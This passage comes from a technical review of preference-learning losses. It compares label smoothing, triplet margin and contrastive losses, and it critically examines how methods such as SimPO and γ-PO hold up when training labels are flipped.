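Smoothing helped in every task, with and without the policy regulariser. It likely stopped the reward model from fitting a small number of labels too confidently. Cheetah Run and Window Open had only 100 labels each, and tasks with more labels worked best with less smoothing. Smoothing was not correcting wrong labels, because a program that knew the true reward had labelled the pairs without errors. Even ε = 0.01, a target of 4.6, improved performance.

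On two tasks, Bai and colleagues also plotted the learned reward over time. Without smoothing, it fluctuated more and strayed further from the true reward. This is evidence that smoothing improves stability, in the sense that the rewards can reliably train a policy, though the ablation doesn't measure how much results varied between runs. The paper's reported 34.8% gain over the best earlier method is for STAR as a whole, not for the margin alone.

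### A margin between representations

A margin loss did worse in an experiment by Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*. Their method first learns to represent clips of behaviour as vectors, using recordings without rewards. It then uses preferences to find a vector that represents the task, moving it towards the vectors of the preferred clips and away from those of the others.

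Their usual loss is *contrastive*. It applies the logistic loss to the difference between two cosine similarities, which measure how closely each clip's vector points in the direction of the task vector. The alternative was a *triplet margin loss*,

max(0, distance to the preferred clip − distance to the other clip + 1),

where both distances start from the same anchor vector. The margin of 1 therefore separates distances between representations and does not require one clip to earn more reward than another by a set amount.

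The two losses also treat well-separated pairs differently. The triplet loss has no gradient once the distances differ by 1. The contrastive loss uses cosine similarities, which lie between −1 and 1, so the gap cannot exceed 2 and the size of the gradient with respect to the gap never falls below about 0.12. Every pair therefore continues to shape the representation under the contrastive loss.

Yang and colleagues compared the losses on 12 simulated tasks with five seeds each. The contrastive loss had the higher mean score on 11 tasks. It averaged 622 against 587 for a running cheetah, 763 against 716 for a two-legged walker and 847 against 754 for a four-legged robot.

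They also report that the margin loss trained unstably in several environments. The spread of the final scores only partly supports this, since the margin loss had the smaller standard deviation on five of the 12 tasks. But the standard deviations differ by more than a factor of three on six tasks, and the contrastive loss had the smaller one on five of these. On Walker Walk, for example, the scores were 961.5 ± 4.2 with the contrastive loss and 843.2 ± 98.2 with the margin loss. Some of this steadiness may come from scores close to the maximum of 1,000, which have little room to vary.

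The experiment does not isolate the effect of the margin, because the triplet version also used Euclidean distance instead of cosine similarity and added a second triplet loss with a margin of zero for ties. The result is a reason not to assume that every loss with a margin is steadier, but it is weak evidence about margins on rewards.

### Wrong labels

Random labelling errors act like extra disagreement, so they shrink the best gap under every loss except the hinge. The hinge's best gap doesn't depend on the size of the majority, which is an advantage when the disagreement comes from labelling errors.

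Sun and colleagues tested whether adaptive margins help with wrong labels by flipping some of Mistral's training labels at random. The table shows the average of the two AlpacaEval 2 win rates and the Arena-Hard win rate. The smoothed version of SimPO uses a fixed rate of label smoothing.

| Labels flipped | SimPO | SimPO with smoothing | SimPO with γ-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 26.9 | 27.1 | 29.0 |
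| 10% | 24.9 | 25.9 | 26.3 |
| 20% | 23.1 | 24.1 | 24.7 |

γ-PO kept the highest score at each level, which Sun and colleagues take as evidence of robustness. But it lost 4.3 points between the first and last rows, compared with 3.8 for ordinary SimPO and 3.0 for the smoothed version. Its advantage was already there with clean labels and did not grow with the noise. There is a possible reason for this in the method itself. If the model has already learned a wrong label, the pair has a large gap, and γ-PO raises its margin.

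Margins inferred from comparisons between preferences depend on a second set of labels, which can also be wrong. When Chittepu and colleagues flipped these labels at random, the random version's win rate fell as the errors increased. When they then made errors more likely for preferences of similar strength, as human errors would be, the win rate stayed between 56% and 59% at every level of noise. They call this robust, but the win rate with clean labels was 62.4%, so even the lowest level of noise removed about half of the method's lead over plain DPO.

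Human labels for control tasks can be worse than the labels in any of these tests. Yang and colleagues checked two sets of human preferences about a simulated hand turning a pen and found that 60% of the labels in one and 55% in the other contradicted the task's reward. If most labels are wrong, training with any of the four losses produces the wrong order, and a larger margin widens the gap in the wrong direction. Their method still scored 70 and 89 on the two datasets, but the labels may have contributed little, because for these tasks they also trained the policy to stay close to the recorded behaviour. Good results under heavy noise can mean that something other than the preferences was guiding the agent, as with rank-game's door task, where performance held up with 60% of the preferences flipped.
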